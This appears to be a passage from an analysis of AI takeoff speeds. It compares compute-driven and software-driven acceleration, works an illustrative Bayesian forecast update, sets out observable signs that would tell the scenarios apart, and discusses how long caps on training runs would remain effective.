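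A past dominated by compute would mean the hardware loops are stronger, because the more capability depends on chips, the more each additional chip adds. The sceptic's evidence therefore supports a slow start better than a takeoff that stays slow. The case for a takeoff that stays slow also assumes that AI cannot greatly shorten the time it takes to build factories and power plants. Permitting, construction times and slow progress in robotics all support that assumption for the next few years.

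Revenue could also create a feedback loop before robots build anything, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and hence better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration alone if the product of its elasticities exceeds 1. If we use Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.45 for the effect of training compute on the time horizon, and leave out data, revenue would have to rise by more than 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the horizon. The horizon has grown nearly 7-fold a year since 2023, so revenue would have to grow at least about 70-fold a year, far above the 10-fold estimated for Anthropic. The revenue loop therefore looks too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, though it can strengthen other feedback loops.

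### An illustrative update

A Bayesian calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far the evidence on compute's role might move a forecast. Suppose someone gives a software-only explosion a 40 per cent chance, then learns that compute supplied a large share of past progress and that many software gains needed larger runs. If this evidence is three-quarters as likely in a world where such an explosion will happen as in one where it will not, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 and the forecast falls to about 33 per cent.

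The prior odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.5, or odds of 1 to 2, so the new probability is 33 per cent.

The ratio is close to 1 because companies were buying chips as fast as they could, which would give compute a large share in either world. It is below 1 because progress is somewhat more likely to have depended on larger runs in a world where software stalls without them. A sceptic might choose 0.5, which would lower the probability to 25 per cent. Someone who expects today's large chip stock to make many unexplored methods useful might choose 1, which would leave the forecast unchanged.

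Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates already includes a reduction for fixed hardware, so applying the ratio to that figure would count the same evidence twice.

The chance of a fast takeoff falls less than the chance of a software-only explosion. Suppose a fast takeoff still happens in a fifth of the cases without an explosion, through a large initial speed-up or quick gains in hardware. The chance of a fast takeoff then falls only from 52 to 47 per cent.

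### What outsiders would see

The scenarios predict different relations between capability and the physical build-out, parts of which outsiders can observe.

| Sign | Chips, power and money set the pace | Software drives an explosion | AI also speeds up hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and data centres | Better models follow the opening of larger sites | Capability rises faster while compute stays roughly flat | Both speed up, with hardware lagging |
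| A shortage of chips or power | Progress slows soon afterwards | Progress barely slows | Progress slows until new factories open |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls at the old rate or more slowly | Falls much faster, even without distillation | Falls while chips also improve faster |
| Leading companies | Those with the most chips | Possibly one with fewer chips but better AI researchers | Those with access to chip designers and factories |

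High spending on chips is weak evidence for a gradual takeoff because companies would want more chips in every scenario. Automated researchers would make each chip more valuable, so a company in the middle of a software-only explosion might spend even more on them.

A single jump in the quality of public models, such as the one with Claude Mythos Preview, is also ambiguous. Several jumps in a row on flat compute would be much stronger evidence that software is driving the gains. Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't qualify, because the company's compute was still rising.

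Outsiders might notice the software scenario late, because companies use new AI systems internally first. Hardware growth is easier to see because it involves factories, power stations and equipment orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report how much AI systems contribute to their research and how fast their algorithms become more efficient.

A takeoff that depended on better chips or robots would also involve more countries than a software-only explosion. Davidson and colleagues think a software-only explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is located, and perhaps inside a single company. Faster chip design would draw in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Large-scale robotic production could favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, including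 China and the Gulf states. More governments could then see what was happening and slow it down.

### How long a cap on training runs would last

A government that limits the size of training runs is relying on software to improve slowly below the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, proposes capping runs at 10^24 FLOP. It notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so it also proposes restricting algorithmic research, which it acknowledges may be controversial.

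If software improved 3-fold a year, developers under the cap would need 2.7 years to match what a run of GPT-4's size, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, could achieve with the methods available when the cap began. If small runs slowed software progress to about 1.7-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, they would need 5.5 years. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied and that there would be less need to ban research.

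That conclusion holds best while people do the research. If AI researchers sped up software progress 8-fold, the 5.5 years would shrink to about eight months. A cap on individual runs would not stop a company from using the rest of its chips for AI researchers and small experiments. The cap would therefore last longest when a software-only explosion is least likely. To guard against such an explosion, governments would also have to limit the total compute that companies devote to automated research.

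Forethought is more doubtful about the opposite policy, allowing larger runs while slowing research on algorithms. AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. But larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to recognise. For example, at today's run sizes, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold. If most future gains depend on scale, a government that allows larger runs will find it hard to stop researchers from discovering those gains.

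Other controls do not depend on the size of a training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Such limits would apply whether progress came from chips or software, but they require reliable measurements of capability and access to companies' unreleased models. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.
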